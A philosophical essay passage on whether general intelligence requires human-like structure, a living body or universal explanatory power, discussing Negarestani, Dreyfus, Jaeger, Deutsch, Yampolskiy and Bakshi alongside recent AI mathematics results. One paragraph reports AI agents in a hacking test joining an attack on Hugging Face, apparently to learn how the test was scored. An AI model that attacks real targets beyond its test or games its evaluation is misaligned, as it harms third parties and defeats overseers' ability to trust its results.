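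Negarestani warns that a theory of intelligence is at greater risk of being parochial if it ignores people altogether. Any theorist describes intelligence using human senses, languages and scientific methods, and one who dismisses the human case as irrelevant has no reason to check how these have shaped the description. For example, a theorist might define intelligence as skill at finding objects, moving around them and predicting where they will go. The definition doesn't mention people, but the tests for it would probably involve objects about the size of a chair, moving slowly enough for the theorist to follow. A system could fail all of these tests and still reason brilliantly about molecules colliding billions of times a second.

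In a 2018 conversation, Negarestani and Mackay discuss another case, a machine that makes coffee people enjoy. Negarestani asks why an AGI would want its coffee to taste good to humans. A café would want that, but we can learn only about human taste from how good the coffee is, and very little about general intelligence.

His advice is sensible but difficult to follow, because functions are hard to separate from structure. Griffiths traces the habit of splitting problems into parts to limited computation. We could call that habit a function, since every finite agent faces problems too big to solve whole, or we could treat the particular parts people choose as peculiar to humans. Some functions on Negarestani's own list may not apply to every reasoner either. Negotiation and persuasion require other agents, and a reasoner could be alone. Robin Mackay, his editor, explains that Negarestani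 takes from Hegel the idea that intelligence always implies a community with a shared language. But a castaway who learned her language from other people can go on reasoning for years without a community. A community may therefore be necessary for developing a mind but not for having one.

### Whether thought needs a living body

Negarestani sees the human body as one local structure among many, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for half a century that intelligence depends on it. In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization*, Johannes Jaeger and colleagues (2024) base an argument similar to Dreyfus's on biology and extend it to every living thing. They start from the problem of working out what matters.

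Suppose a woman is reading in her kitchen when a pan starts to hiss, a bus goes past and a cloud dims the light. She gets up to check the pan. A programmer could give a robot the rule that hissing pans matter, but the rule shouldn't apply if the hiss comes from a cookery programme on the radio. The robot would then need another rule about when to apply the first one, and another about when to apply that. No list of rules can apply itself, which is the problem Carroll's Tortoise raised.

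The woman doesn't need a list, because some things already matter to her. She can be burned, go hungry or lose her home. Any living thing has to keep rebuilding itself from food and air or it dies, so events can be good or bad for it before it does any reasoning. Jaeger and colleagues argue that a computation can begin only after an organism has defined a problem, and they conclude that no algorithm could fully capture the ability to define problems. A program has only the goals that people or training gave it, and nothing that happens is good or bad for the program itself.

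According to this argument, a thinker needs a living body that can be hungry or in pain, but doesn't need to be able to move. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, still have such bodies. They often never walk, but their intelligence is usually normal.

Bakshi reports some evidence that the body contributes to good judgement. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients who had lost access to the bodily signals that normally influence decisions. They could still reason logically but made systematically bad choices. This is good evidence about how human brains make decisions, but much weaker evidence about other reasoners, which may not need such signals to decide well.

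In a related argument about meaning, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad pointed out that nobody could learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only with other Chinese words. Some words have to connect to something other than words. Bakshi accepts this argument but notes that non-biological sensors could make the connection. A thermometer can connect "hot" to hot things without being alive. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, similarly claims that truly capable agents need to be embedded in physical reality, with real sensors and limited energy, but doesn't require them to be organisms.

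The argument about goals is harder to answer. One objection is that people didn't choose their basic goals either. Natural selection gave us hunger and a fear of heights, much as training gives a model its goals. Jaeger and colleagues can reply that an organism keeps itself alive by pursuing its goals, while a program would run just as well with different ones. But people also care about things that do nothing for their survival, such as number theory, and some have died for a cause. These concerns may have grown out of bodily needs, but concerns might still be able to arise in another way.

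Engineers might also build a machine with something at stake, such as a robot that has to find its own power and replace its own worn parts, and that stops for good if it fails. If defenders of the argument object that the robot only follows a program for recharging, they need to say what a bacterium swimming towards sugar has that the robot lacks. Their best answer is that the bacterium continually produces the parts it is made of, but an artificial organism could do that too. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that an AGI would have to maintain itself as living things do, not that it would need a human body. This requirement would rule out ordinary software but not every artificial system.

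#### Research mathematics without a body

The argument seems to predict that systems without living bodies will fail when they have to work out what is relevant. Critics of AI have made such predictions before. Dreyfus wrote dismissively about chess programs in 1965 and lost to one in 1967. But critics could easily discount this loss, because the rules of chess determine which moves are possible and who has won.

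Research mathematics is a more serious test. A mathematician has to find the few useful ideas among a huge number of known results, usually without being told where to look. In July 2025 the best AI score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, was about 5 per cent. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

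Even if many of those turn out to be wrong, it is no longer plausible that a system needs a living body to find relevant ideas in mathematics. Defenders of the argument can reply that mathematics still has a clear standard of success, and that people chose which problems were worth solving. Less clearly defined work does seem to be harder for machines. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents might have lacked a sense of what mattered, or just ordinary research experience, and newer models have come out since. The experiment gives no evidence that the agents failed because they had no body.

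AI systems can also pursue aims that nobody assigned. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test was scored. This is some evidence that a program can decide for itself what is worth investigating, but learning how the test was scored plausibly served an aim that training had already given the agents, which was to score well.

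A defender of the view that a mind needs a living body can also argue that even if a model writes a correct proof, the proof means nothing to it. On this view, the model cares about the answer no more than a calculator does. No list of solved problems could refute this claim, because it doesn't predict that the model will fail at any task. An AGI is by definition a system that can do a certain range of cognitive work, so a machine could be an AGI even if nothing mattered to it. The remaining question is whether the machine would have beliefs and goals or only behave as if it did. Cherniak's standard is whether an agent's beliefs guide what it does and let others predict it, and that doesn't require a living body. Someone who thinks a living body is required needs a different account of belief and a reason to prefer it.

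### Whether people are general thinkers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained and limited only by speed and memory. His argument starts from computation. A universal computer can run any program given enough time and memory, and so can a person with enough paper and patience. Deutsch thinks that believing another mind could understand something we never could, even with unlimited time, notes and machines, is like believing in the supernatural, because it implies that some things are beyond all explanation for us. On this view, an AGI would also be a universal explainer and would differ from us only in speed and memory.

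The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from running a program to understanding it. Someone could work through a chess program by hand, make an excellent move and have no idea why it was good. Deutsch also needs the claim that people could grasp any explanation they could write down and check. That may be true, but the universality of computers doesn't prove it.

A difference only in speed and memory can also be enormous. A person who checked one step of an argument every second, without sleeping, would check about 3.8 billion steps in 120 years. A computer that checked a billion steps a second would do the same in less than four seconds. If an explanation has a trillion steps and no shorter version, no human will follow it to the end.

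Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, argues that humans are not general intelligences. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and gives examples of things that programs have learned and people can't, such as predicting from a photograph of a retina whether somebody smokes. He also quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who says that human intelligence is "nowhere near general". LeCun asks us to imagine a device that scrambles the million or so fibres of a baby's optic nerve, always in the same way. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points.

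Deutsch could accept all of these examples. Neighbouring points in a scene are usually about equally bright, so the fibres that carry their signals tend to be active together. Scientists could record the signals in the scrambled nerve, use this pattern to work out which fibres belonged side by side, and build a device to unscramble them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to count what a person can do with tools.

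| Task | A person without tools | People with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing through a scrambled optic nerve | Could not learn to see normally, in LeCun's view | Could work out the scrambling and reverse it |
| Finding the longest route through a set of points | Does worse than a very simple rule | Can follow the rule |
| Telling from a retina whether someone smokes | Cannot | Can build a program that does it |

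Chollet, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, gives the second example. People are fairly good at finding short routes and much worse at finding long ones, probably because our ancestors had no reason to look for long routes.

LeCun's example also shows why specialisation can be useful. A neural network that connects every input to every unit in its first layer learns equally well from scrambled and unscrambled pictures. But it usually learns ordinary pictures less efficiently than a network that, like the visual cortex, is built to treat neighbouring points as related. More generally, the No Free Lunch theorem shows that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. For example, if every sequence of coin tosses is equally likely, no method can predict the next toss correctly more than half the time on average.

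No agent can therefore be general in the sense of doing better than chance across all conceivable problems. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could avoid the theorem by choosing from a large collection of algorithms, but the theorem also applies to the algorithm that does the choosing. The better reply is that our universe doesn't produce all possible problems equally often, and an agent needs to be good only at the kinds that occur.

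Yampolskiy's definition is also too demanding. Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert Whiteley's sentence. Every agent, including any AGI, has a similar sentence of its own, so each misses some truth that others can state. If the definition were loosened to allow such exceptions, Yampolskiy would probably be right about people without tools, and Deutsch might be right about people with them.

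The dispute affects how much we can learn about AGI from humans. If LeCun is right, human minds are full of adaptations to a particular kind of body and environment, and we should expect many of their features to be contingent. If Deutsch is right, the ability to explain is the same in every mind that has it, although those minds could still differ in their senses, their memories and what they care about.

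### Applying a test of necessity

Bakshi counts a property as necessary only if a system without it would fail across some wide range of tasks. He concedes that this method is "easier to state than to discharge". He thinks he can defend the necessity of causal reasoning and of connecting symbols with the world better than the necessity of a body or a social life.

His treatment of the body illustrates the difficulty. He concludes that the evidence doesn't support the strong claim that general intelligence requires a body, and defends only the moderate claim that a body provides ways of thinking that language alone can't. By his own criterion, that isn't enough to make the body a requirement, because a general intelligence might manage without those ways of thinking. But he still includes embodiment among his twenty-three constraints, and it is one of the six he discusses in detail.

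The criterion works better for ruling properties out than for establishing them. If a system without a body does well at some kind of task, such tasks don't require a body, but if it fails, the missing body is only one possible cause. Similarly, a robot may fail to fold a shirt because it never had a childhood spent handling things, or just because its fingers are clumsy.

Bakshi tries to make his claims testable by predicting that no single advance will bring proportional gains in both bodily and non-bodily tasks within one generation of models. If one model improved about equally at controlling a robot arm and at mathematics, without special training for either, he would count that against his view. But the prediction could come true even if general intelligence doesn't require a body. If models kept getting better at mathematics while robots stayed clumsy, the prediction would hold, yet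 we would have more reason to think that mathematics doesn't depend on having a body.
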